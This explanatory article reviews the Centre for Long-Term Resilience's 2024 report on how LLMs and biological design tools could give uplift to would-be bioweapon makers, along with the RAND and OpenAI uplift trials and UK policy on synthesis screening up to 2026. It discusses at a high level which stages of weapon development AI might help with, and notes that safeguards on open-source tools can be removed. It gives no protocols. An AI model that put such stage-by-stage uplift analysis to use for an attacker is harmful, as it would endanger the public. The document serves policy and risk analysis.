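# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 report on AI and biological misuse

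## What was known about AI and biological weapons before July 2024

*The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* is a report on how artificial intelligence could change the routes to a biological weapon within a few years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published it in July 2024. Sophie Rose, Richard Moulange, James Smith and Cassidy Nelson wrote the report, which covers two kinds of AI. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general models that learn mainly from text. Biological tools (BTs) are specialised models that learn from biological data, for example to predict or design proteins.

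The Centre for Long-Term Resilience writes mostly for the British government. Its *Our Work* page for spring 2024 lists advice to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comments on the Cabinet Office's draft risk assessments and oral evidence to a House of Lords committee on engineering biology. Nelson was its head of biosecurity policy at the time and Rose was senior biosecurity policy manager, according to its *Our Team* page. Moulange has a Cambridge doctorate in biostatistical machine learning, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted in introducing an interview with him. The four published a policy paper on biological tools in March 2024, with Smith as lead author.

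### Where AI could make a difference

Biosecurity researchers describe the making of a biological weapon as a risk chain, a sequence of stages that must all succeed. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divides the chain into six stages: forming the intention to do harm, choosing a means, obtaining biological data, producing the physical agent, testing it and dispersing it.

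Each stage has its own probability of success. If each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already succeeded, the chance of the whole attempt is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A tool's effect therefore depends heavily on which stage it helps with. To use invented numbers, improving a stage that already succeeds nine times in ten can raise P by at most about 11 per cent, while raising a hard stage's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies P by five. The 2024 paper's rough ratings place most of the difficulty late in the chain. The first three stages need little time, money or knowledge, production and testing need a lot of all three, and dispersal falls somewhere between. These ratings are illustrative. Nobody had the data to estimate the probabilities, and the paper states that such assessments rest on expert judgement.

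Much of the difficulty in the laboratory comes from tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly get from text. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

The other basic term is uplift, which means how much better someone does a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A chatbot that supplies a dangerous fact provides no uplift if a search engine supplies the same fact just as easily. The early alarm about chatbots rested partly on tests that did not make this comparison. In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that LLMs would make dangerous agents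 widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues point out that no group attempted the same task with the internet alone.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argued that LLMs mainly lower barriers, so more people can cause harm, while biological tools mainly raise the ceiling, so skilled people can cause worse harm. Most of the later discussion followed this distinction.

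Sandbrink's argument about LLMs starts from the failures of past weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, a laboratory and a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, yet it failed to make a working biological weapon. One hypothesis is that the scientist misunderstood a basic point about the organism he was working with. On another project he had the written protocols but could not get the procedure to work. An LLM can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and raise problems the user had not thought of, whereas a search engine returns only what the user knows to ask for. Sandbrink expected later versions of LLMs to help with failed experiments as well.

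Sandbrink thought that chatbots would remain largely unable to teach "somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette. He was less confident that this limit applied to small, unwritten adjustments to a protocol that a person could put into words, or to knowledge spread across several specialisms. An AI laboratory assistant might supply some of both. In the longer term, LLMs that direct laboratory robots could reduce the need for manual skill and let a small group do work that once took a large team. Large teams are hard to keep secret, which hampered the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

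Sandbrink gives different reasons for expecting biological tools to raise the maximum possible harm. Some biologists think that evolution imposes a trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how severe a disease it causes, and design tools might one day overcome it. States have also found biological weapons unattractive because their effects are hard to predict and can harm the user's own side. More predictable weapons would weaken that restraint. A nearer-term worry concerns synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. Screening that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences offers less protection once software can propose unfamiliar ones.

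He cautioned that very few people want to cause such harm, and that designing an optimised pathogen would take a great deal of skill, time and money even with AI. He added that the two effects could merge, because an LLM might let an amateur operate a specialised tool in plain language. (In 2026, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argued that LLM agents running biological tools affect the floor and ceiling together.) He called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies measuring how much uplift AI provides compared with the internet.

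The part of the argument about the ceiling of harm drew a sceptical reply within months. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* argues that conventional engineering could in principle produce anything an AI tool designs, given enough rounds of design and testing, and that analysts should assume similar consequences until someone proves otherwise. On this view, AI's benefit is to reduce the number of rounds, and even that is hard to measure. The paper describes a machine-learning method that improved on a traditional one nearly 29-fold in an engineering task. However, the method took more than a year to develop, during which the researchers could have run many traditional rounds, and the variant that did best on the first task did worst on a second, very similar one.

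The reply is a good answer to loose claims that AI could produce the otherwise impossible. It is weaker against Sandbrink's practical point, because a real weapons programme has limited time and money, and a design that needs far fewer rounds may become feasible for the first time. Neither side had measurements showing how often this happens.

### CLTR's first report, October 2023

CLTR published Rose and Nelson's *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* on 18 October 2023. In *Report launch*, they described their aim as making a more specific case for where and how AI tools may contribute to misuse. They examined each stage of weapon development, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and asked what AI could add. They gave particular attention to tools with specialised abilities in the life sciences.

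Rose and Nelson also sorted AI-enabled biological tools by what the tools can do, how mature that ability is and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues define the category as the range of narrow but highly capable AI tools that learn from biological data. The tools have little else in common. A program that predicts the shape of a protein, for example, raises different concerns from one that proposes a new protein.

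This method gives governments specific things to watch, which Sandbrink's claim that biological tools "raise the ceiling" does not. Its list of capabilities, with the maturity of each, shows what to monitor first, and its stage-by-stage account shows where an intervention might break the chain. Nelson and Rose worried that threats would be either overstated or missed, but the method could not measure anything. In comments to the US standards institute, the nonprofit SecureBio credited both Sandbrink and the CLTR authors with the two mechanisms of lower barriers and a higher ceiling. OpenAI also cited both sources when it designed an experiment on the first mechanism.

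### The RAND study

Two controlled studies appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) carried out the first for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They recruited 45 researchers to work in teams of three. Each team played a hostile non-state group in one of four scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. The main comparison was between eight teams with an LLM and the internet, four using each of two models, and four teams with only the internet. Three other teams had unusual mixes of experience and were not included in that comparison.

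Four judges with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security rated the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score, the geometric mean √(B × O). This gives a lower score to plans that are much stronger in one area than the other. For example, scores of 3 and 3 give 3.0, while 5 and 1 give 2.2.

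The teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. Mouton and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the LLMs had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs of the time.

The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "No significant difference" means that the data are consistent with no effect, but with only twelve teams they are also consistent with a wide range of effects. The published team scores give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a change of roughly 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, or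 some 120 teams. Even the 1.0 figure is optimistic, because a true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

Scores varied so much between teams, for reasons unrelated to AI, that an effect of a few tenths of a point would not show up. Three teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, and their scores spanned four points. One, whose members knew little about biology or LLMs, scored 1.25; a standard team scored 3.24; and a team of people highly experienced with LLMs scored 5.24, the best result of all fifteen. Only half the judges rated that last plan, and it skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, even the best team seems to have owed its result to careful reading of published research, with little help from the model.

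The low scores are more informative. No plan in either group reached 7, the lowest score the judges called satisfactory, and an extra 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan to only 4.3. That supports the view that planning was hard with or without a chatbot, although the researchers conceded that their volunteers may simply have been poor stand-ins for real attackers. The models' safeguards also affected the result. One of the two LLMs refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and the study did not test models without safeguards or specially adapted models.

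### The OpenAI study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with a narrower task. The participants were 50 people with biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours and answered five research questions, one for each stage from idea to release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had been written with AI help. The researchers also recorded how long each participant took and how difficult they found the task.

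Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may be partly because chatbot answers are long, while people who search the web do not write down everything they find. Innovation scores were low in every group, and access to the model did not measurably save time.

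None of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who run dozens of tests will get some apparent successes by luck, so the correction requires stronger evidence from each test, which also makes real effects easier to miss. The OpenAI team said the difference in total accuracy would have counted as significant if they had tested nothing else. They also doubted that the usual convention suits this kind of work, because a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects.

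The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise or from the unrestricted model they used, so the study cannot show that AI helps experts more than beginners. The experts used a special research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent part of their time struggling with its safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

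### What the two results could support

Mouton and colleagues at RAND reported no measurable help, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". These findings are compatible, because RAND's twelve teams were probably too few to detect an improvement of the size OpenAI saw, if the scales can be compared at all. The studies were not wholly independent. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks.

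Neither study had participants do laboratory work. OpenAI's questions covered every stage of the chain, but they tested only whether people could find and write down the right information. The OpenAI researchers were surprised by how much of it was already online, and suspected that the bottleneck was laboratory access and expertise. The historical record is consistent with this. RAND's researchers counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, about one in 5,800, with a median death toll of zero. If the hard part is physical, a trial of information access doesn't measure the steps in the chain that most affect the risk. The trials also didn't test biological tools, or whether AI could help anyone create a new kind of threat.

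The US congressional commission on emerging biotechnology also judged in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon (NSCEB, 2024). It described them as sometimes very helpful and sometimes wildly inaccurate on scientific questions.

All of this evidence concerned the models of 2023. RAND's teams used LLMs that were available that summer, and the students in OpenAI's study used a version of GPT-4 from June. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the task was beyond the models' abilities, so a later model might close the gap quickly or never close it. RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

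## The July 2024 report: threat pathways and judgments of uplift

The RAND and OpenAI trials measured what a few dozen volunteers could do with the chatbots of 2023. In July 2024, Rose and her colleagues at CLTR asked more broadly which actors AI could help, through which capabilities, and by how much.

The account below is second-hand, based on later works that cite the report. The main ones are Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which repeats some of the report's judgments on LLMs, and the review by Peppin and colleagues, which also covers biological tools. Neither work gives a time horizon or a level of confidence for the judgments. Peppin and colleagues thank Moulange, one of the report's four authors, for comments on their review, so it is less likely to seriously misread the report.

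### The actors

Shanghai AI Lab takes four kinds of actor from the report. The largest is a "moderately capable" group of several hundred researchers with doctoral-level but not world-class skills. At the other end is a novice working at home who knows less biology than an undergraduate. The table lists all four, with the uplift each could get from two LLM abilities: reasoning about science at an expert level and troubleshooting laboratory work.

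| Actor | People and expertise | Facilities | Uplift from scientific reasoning | Uplift from troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable group | Hundreds of researchers, doctoral level | Sophisticated, but not state of the art | Considerable | Moderate |
| Somewhat capable group | Tens of researchers, doctoral level in narrow fields | Possibly moderately sophisticated | Considerable | Significant |
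| Highly skilled individual | Postdoctoral expertise in a specific field | Limited access | Considerable | Significant |
| Novice | Less than undergraduate knowledge of biology | Basic, at home | Not given | Significant |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) states that the CLTR report separated individuals from groups and graded each by ability in four areas: biological research, AI research, training large general models, and customising existing ones. The AI skills matter because anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but adapting a specialised biological model to a new purpose takes some knowledge of machine learning. A team of good biologists without that knowledge could therefore gain a lot from an LLM but very little from a biological tool.

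Definitions this specific also show how easily people can misunderstand each other when they use the word "novice". Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI's counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Both descriptions fit people who may know much more than CLTR's novice, such as the students in OpenAI's 2024 trial.

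Zhang calls CLTR's profiles valuable but specific to one domain. His own scheme, which he designed to cover cyberattacks as well, also grades an actor's money and time, either of which could change a judgment of uplift. A lone scientist with a year can recover from failures that would end a one-month attempt, and so may need less help from AI.

### LLMs as a source of expertise

An LLM with expert-level scientific reasoning can combine findings from several fields, explain them in plain language and help predict the results of experiments. Shanghai AI Lab places the main effect early in the risk chain, when an actor is choosing an approach and working out a design. Without this help, someone might spend months on an idea that a specialist would dismiss at once.

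The report rates the uplift as "considerable" for both kinds of group and for the highly skilled individual. One likely reason people with doctorates would gain so much from a chatbot is that their expertise is narrow. A weapons project crosses several disciplines, and a specialist in one may be close to a beginner in another.

Novices do not appear among the beneficiaries, which seems inconsistent with Shanghai AI Lab's own remark that such models lower barriers to knowledge once confined to specialists. Both may be true, because better ideas help at the early stages of the risk chain, but an untrained person working in a home laboratory will probably still fail at production.

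### LLMs as a laboratory adviser

Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. An LLM can read a written procedure, and in some cases a photograph, then suggest a correction and revise it after the user reports the result. It can also adjust its advice to the user's skill level. Shanghai AI Lab considers troubleshooting most important when an actor is producing the biological agent, because technical execution is often the main obstacle at that stage.

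The ratings follow a different order from those for scientific reasoning. Novices, skilled individuals and the smaller groups could all get "significant" uplift, while the largest groups would get only "moderate" uplift. This makes sense if the LLM substitutes for an experienced colleague, because someone working alone, especially in secret, has nobody to ask for the help that is readily available in an organisation with hundreds of researchers.

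This is a bolder claim than the one about information, because much of the difficulty lies at this stage. Sandbrink's caveat about manual skill applies too. Equipment, materials and the later work of testing and release remain obstacles however good the advice is.

Peppin and colleagues found few empirical studies of this route. Their one example is OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model, from later in 2024. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that it did not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack hands-on skills. This does not strictly contradict CLTR's rating for novices. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand, to use invented numbers, that would be a hundredfold uplift, but the novice would still almost certainly fail.

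The example also shows a weakness in the ratings. Neither citing work gives numbers for "moderate", "considerable" or "significant", so a reader cannot tell whether they describe a relative or an absolute gain. The distinction is important for a government, because a hundredfold gain for people who almost never succeed may matter less than a 20% gain for a group that was already close to succeeding.

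### Biological tools

The judgment on biological tools is narrower. Peppin and colleagues cite the CLTR report, with two other works, for the view that the risk comes mainly from states and from sophisticated users with advanced knowledge of both biology and machine learning. A design can cause harm only if someone physically produces it, which requires experience with living cells or genomes, costly materials and usually an organisation with staff.

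Peppin and colleagues gave further reasons to doubt the tools of 2024. Several studies had found that protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold worked less well in drug-design software than experimentally measured structures. Biological data are also expensive to produce and often proprietary, so they expected progress to be uneven and hard to predict. They knew of no case of anyone using a biological tool to cause real harm.

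They go on to argue that a small pool of capable users reduces the scale of the risk and the number of places that need watching. The second point is sound, because a government can more easily monitor a few hundred organisations than millions of chatbot accounts. The first needs a further assumption. Expected harm depends on three things:

expected harm = number of capable actors × chance that each tries and succeeds × damage per success

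Restricting the tools to experts keeps the number of people who can use them small, but Sandbrink worried that biological tools would increase the damage a successful attack could do. If a hundredth as many people can use a tool, but a success would do a thousand times the damage, the expected harm is ten times greater, other things being equal. Having few users would therefore keep the risk small only if the tools also added little to the worst outcome, which nobody had measured.

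### When an LLM operates the tool

The two kinds of AI are harder to keep apart if LLMs make biological tools easier to use, as Sandbrink had suggested they might. Peppin and colleagues, citing the CLTR report, write that LLMs let people do the programming that computational biology requires by describing what they want in ordinary language. Many biological tools come as research code, which a biologist who cannot program may never get to work.

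That would weaken one of the two reasons for expecting only sophisticated users to benefit. Machine-learning expertise would matter less, although laboratory expertise would still be needed. The group of concern would then include capable biologists with no background in AI.

It was much harder to say how much uplift comes from combining LLMs with biological tools. Shanghai AI Lab says that this combination, and AI that conducts biological research by itself, could significantly affect what attackers can do, but it tested neither because no standard benchmarks existed. Moulange has since told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to increasingly send their biology questions to AI agents over the next few years.

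### One pathway from start to finish

The highly skilled individual with an LLM is a useful example because both ratings apply. This person might be a scientist with postdoctoral training in one field, limited access to a laboratory and a firm intention to do harm.

At the planning stage, the scientist knows one part of the problem well and the rest poorly. The LLM supplies knowledge from neighbouring fields and identifies ideas that are unlikely to work, which accounts for the "considerable" uplift. The next obstacle is obtaining physical materials, and an LLM's advice does not remove synthesis screening.

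The "significant" uplift would apply to production. Experiments fail often, even for trained people, and a scientist working alone who cannot discuss a failure with colleagues may never find its cause. The LLM could save a project that would otherwise have stalled. But the scientist still has to do the work by hand, with limited equipment, and hide it from anyone who shares the laboratory.

Testing and release require different skills again, and neither of the two ratings is mainly about them. The scientist cannot easily practise, and a mistake may lead to illness or arrest. So AI might help a good deal at two stages of the pathway, but older barriers remain at the stages between and after them. Whether the whole pathway becomes much more dangerous depends on which stage was the bottleneck. The report's ratings are worrying if it was production, but they matter much less if it was obtaining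 materials or carrying out the release.

An individual who uses software to gain some of a large team's breadth of expertise also avoids having to keep a large team secret. This may be the best reason to take the ratings for individuals seriously.

### What the judgments rest on

Shanghai AI Lab introduces the uplift ratings with the words "experts hypothesize", which is a fair description because none of the ratings is an experimental result.

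The rating for scientific reasoning is the one most closely tied to experiments, but "considerable" uplift is a stronger claim than the results of either the RAND or the OpenAI trial support. The rating is defensible if it is meant to account for better future models, but it is then partly an extrapolation.

There was even less evidence on troubleshooting, although the report's highest ratings fall there. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues still described public studies of hands-on work as rare in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), and those that existed were small, short or both. They cite the CLTR report when arguing that such gaps in testing matter to society, and they tried to fill one with their own trial of 153 novices.

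The judgment on biological tools rests on different evidence, about what it takes to use the software and how difficult the laboratory work was in past weapons programmes. This evidence supports conclusions about who could use the tools in 2024 better than predictions about who will be able to use them later, because a better interface can quickly reduce the expertise required.

Later authors have used the report in very different ways. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites pages 6 and 7 in a passage warning that LLMs and biological tools could make advanced bioengineering far more accessible. Peppin and colleagues cite it in a review that found no immediate risk from the models of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists it in its references. The report gives some basis for both the alarmed and the sceptical reading, because its high ratings concern help that LLMs might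 give to many people, while its judgment on biological tools concerns only a few.

Shanghai AI Lab put the ratings to the most practical use, choosing what to test based on them. It gave 18 LLMs a set of biology benchmarks. On one, which involves finding the critical error in a laboratory procedure, the best model scored 45.1 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for human experts. Such a score shows that the model has knowledge needed for troubleshooting, but not that a novice could get that knowledge out of the model and use it in the lab, which is what the rating of "significant" uplift means.

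## The recommendations to the UK government and what followed, 2024 to 2026

On 27 March 2024, about four months before their report on threat pathways, the same four authors published a policy paper for the British government. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* dealt only with biological tools. The leading AI companies had already agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) evaluate their general-purpose models before release, and to address any problems it found. Britain had no comparable arrangement for biological tools, and Smith and colleagues thought that such specialised software would need different measures.

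### What the March 2024 paper recommended

Smith and colleagues wanted the government to assess the risks of biological tools regularly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would lead the assessments, and AISI, which is part of DSIT, would carry them out by reviewing scientific and professional literature and consulting experts. Ministers would use the results to decide which standards should apply to which tools, and where research on reducing the risks was most urgent.

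The Centre also called for research into technical safeguards, restrictions that developers build into a tool. These might block harmful sequences, reject requests about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, or limit some functions to approved users. Under the proposal, AISI would add biological tools to its own safety research, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funding body for British science, would fund work elsewhere. Nobody yet knew which safeguards would work on which tools, and the Centre wanted options ready by the time an assessment identified a danger.

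Finally, the report recommended that DSIT write guidelines for responsible development, so that developers would not release risky tools without safeguards. DSIT would ask developers to commit voluntarily while it looked into other ways to encourage compliance.

None of these measures would be binding. Smith and colleagues thought regulation was premature because neither the risks nor the possible remedies were understood well enough to decide what a law should cover. They also worried that regulation could hinder useful research. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, now uses biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to humans. A badly drafted rule against software that predicts how pathogens behave could restrict that work. But a lack of understanding justifies waiting only while someone is working to improve it,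 so the case for delay depended heavily on the regular assessments.

### Why CLTR preferred risk assessments to evaluations

AISI and the AI companies examine LLMs mainly through evaluations, which test a model directly. An automated evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In red teaming, people try to get harmful information out of the model. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argued that neither method would transfer easily to BTs.

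One difficulty is that the tools vary so much. An evaluation for software that designs proteins does not work on software that assembles genomes, and each tool takes particular skills to operate. Chatbots are easier to test in this respect because a tester can ask them all the same question.

The government could test only the riskiest tools, but it would first have to find them. Leading biological tools come from many universities and firms, and some need fairly little computing power to train, whereas the most capable LLMs come from a few companies and need enormous amounts. Smith and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The US reporting threshold at the time for models trained on biological sequences was 10²³, roughly 33 times as many. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, counted at most three publicly known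 models above that threshold.

No one knew which stage of weapon development was the main bottleneck either, so it was unclear which tools mattered most. The answer might differ between actors. A group with few resources could gain most from tools that save laboratory work, while a well-funded group could gain most from tools that improve a design.

Evaluations can also be dangerous. To test whether a tool can complete a step towards a weapon, someone has to work out how to do it, and the test becomes a set of instructions. Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, explains why this is worse for biological tools than for chatbots. Chatbot testers mostly check whether a beginner can obtain what experts already know, whereas a test of a design tool might produce harmful knowledge that nobody had before. Confirming that a design works could also mean making it.

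Smith and colleagues did not rule out evaluations, but proposed starting with a broad, cheap review of many kinds of tool, which might identify a few high-risk categories. If reviewing the literature and consulting experts did not establish how dangerous those were, red teamers could examine them, and their findings could be turned into automated tests for later models.

A literature review is limited by what developers publish. A team that builds a tool for vaccine research has little reason to measure how much it would help an attacker, so a reviewer must often infer the danger from results on harmless tasks. The method is better for deciding where to look more closely than for showing that a tool is safe.

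### The case for firmer rules

Halstead agreed that governments should start with literature reviews, and cited CLTR for the idea. Moulange, Nelson and Smith commented on his drafts, so his support is not fully independent. He was more doubtful about voluntary measures.

Self-regulation is easiest among a few similar companies, but the makers of biological tools are numerous, varied and spread over many countries, and all of them would have to follow the same norms. Most leading tools are also open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and can generally remove their safeguards easily. Halstead concluded that if governments decide certain safeguards are necessary, they will probably have to require them by law.

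This is a serious objection to CLTR's plans for safeguards and guidelines. A built-in refusal gives little protection if the user can delete it, and voluntary guidelines will appeal most to developers who were already careful. But a law does not fully solve the problem either. Halstead himself notes that developers might move to a country with weaker rules, and a British law could not control copies of a tool that people abroad had already downloaded.

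Halstead's firmest proposal was that governments make synthesis screening compulsory, including for privately funded research. Screening takes place where a digital design becomes a physical substance, so it can stop an order whatever software the customer used. It also reduces risks unrelated to AI. By his account, the price of made-to-order genes fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016, so cost was becoming a much weaker barrier.

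His view of the tools themselves was closer to CLTR's. He thought governments might eventually need to approve especially risky tools before publication, and that repeated reviews would show whether this had become necessary.

### The Global Risk Index

The first large review of this kind came from outside government. In 2025 RAND Europe worked with CLTR to produce the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. The researchers rated 57 state-of-the-art tools for dangerous capabilities and dual-use potential, meaning that a tool for legitimate research could also be used for harm. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment.

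Several of the Red tools can predict viral mutations that might evade immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so a ban on the whole category would hinder their work.

Thirteen of the 57 tools, or 23 per cent, are rated Red. The 57 are leading tools, so that share is little guide to the thousands of ordinary programs that biologists use. A Red rating also covers only the software, not the laboratory work that an attacker would still have to do.

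According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, 61.5 per cent of the high-risk tools (eight of 13) were fully open source. Research on safeguards can do little about the copies of those eight tools that people already have, though it could still affect their successors.

According to the same summary, only 3 per cent of a wider set of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had safeguards. This figure is hard to interpret because most biological tools pose little risk and may not need safeguards. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be more useful.

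The Index weakened the argument that regulation was premature, because it gave governments a shortlist of 13 of the riskiest biological tools, which they could not have identified in March 2024. Governments still lacked direct measurements of how much those tools would increase an attacker's chances of success.

RAND Europe's own recommendations had moved in this direction by January 2026. In seminar slides published by the Asia Centre for Health Security (ACHS, 2026), it calls for urgent evaluations and red teaming of priority tools, investment in safeguards and oversight, better analysis of costs and benefits, and international coordination. This is consistent with the order that Smith and colleagues had proposed, since a broad review had now produced a short list of tools to test. Their worry that the tests could create dangerous information still applies.

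One experiment on the slides helps explain the urgency. Researchers used generative AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, then made working versions of some of them in a laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that AI can design a whole functioning virus.

An index of fast-changing software soon goes out of date, and RAND describes most existing assessments as static. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to track new tools continuously. Under the plan, automated web searches would find new tools, a specialised language model would do an initial sort based on their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that look most serious. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. Halstead had warned that even a review of published work can draw attention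 to dangerous information, and restricting access is one way to limit that risk.

The observatory will also include a calculator for developers, who will enter a tool's characteristics and release plans and receive an estimate of its risk with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not certify a tool as safe. The calculator would give developers some of the help that CLTR had wanted DSIT's guidelines to provide, but without the backing of a government standard.

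RAND went further in August 2026 with a report that proposes nine measures against a large-scale attack, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They include protecting biological tools and the datasets behind them, disrupting access to materials, and detecting misuse early. The report also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, on the reasoning that an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it.

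### Synthesis screening: voluntary so far

The UK government acted sooner on materials than on software. DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on 8 October 2024. It covers companies that make or resell synthetic DNA and RNA, manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines, and their customers.

Under the guidance, a seller should verify who the customer is, ask what the order is for and check whether it contains a "sequence of concern", broadly one that matches a regulated pathogen or toxin. If it does, the seller should confirm that the customer has a legitimate use, and report the order to the police if suspicions remain. Manufacturers should sell machines that can make such sequences only to users they have verified, and should build screening into the machines.

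UK law already requires people to notify the Home Office before keeping certain dangerous materials, and making a biological weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But these laws apply to the person who holds or uses the material. They do not require sellers to screen orders, and a statutory rule would add that requirement.

The guidance mentions AI as one of several technologies that may increase the risk, and DSIT invites researchers to develop more accurate screening. Today's method looks for resemblance to known threats, so it can miss unfamiliar designs. Making it compulsory would therefore help most against known threats, and any law would have to allow the method to change.

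DSIT and RAND Europe later surveyed British users and providers on how many had adopted screening and what barriers they faced. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of a cost-benefit analysis of screening that CLTR had published the month before. The minister, Lord Vallance, replied in February that DSIT was still monitoring uptake of the voluntary guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026), but did not say whether CLTR's analysis was right.

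The most detailed official statement since then is the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report of 14 July on the 2023 strategy of the same name. Ministers planned to decide within twelve months whether to put screening on a statutory footing, and to "scope options to legislate" on the risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities as soon as parliamentary time allowed. These plans are the closest the government has come to regulating biological tools, but they don't include a commitment to introduce a bill. The Starmer government, which made them, has since left office, leaving the decisions to its successor. In October screening was still voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

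CLTR had access to the people making these decisions. It sits on the government's advisory panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology, and it presented its cost-benefit analysis to DSIT and the panel in January 2026. Moulange later went on secondment to the government (Wiblin, 2026). This does not show that CLTR caused any particular policy. DSIT presents the screening guidance as part of the 2023 strategy, which came before both of CLTR's 2024 publications on AI and biology.

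### The AI Security Institute and MI5

AISI, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, works mainly on general-purpose models. Halstead noted in AISI's early days that it also supported work on biological tools but had reported little about it. Its later public reporting has also focused on general-purpose models. The *Frontier Trends Report* of December 2025 covers frontier models, and the UK Government promised a second edition that would assess what those models can do in biology.

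The July 2026 progress report lists neither a recurring government assessment of biological tools nor guidelines for their developers among its achievements or plans for responsible innovation. The closest item is a revised UKRI statement on research that others could misuse, which sets out what UKRI expects of the people and organisations it funds. The statement could affect many university developers, because UKRI can attach conditions to its grants, but not private companies that work without them. AISI may be doing more on biological tools than it publishes, since secrecy is normal in this field. Going by the public record, RAND and CLTR have done most of the work that the March 2024 paper recommended the government do.

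In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in his annual speech that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. He said terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to attack (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026).

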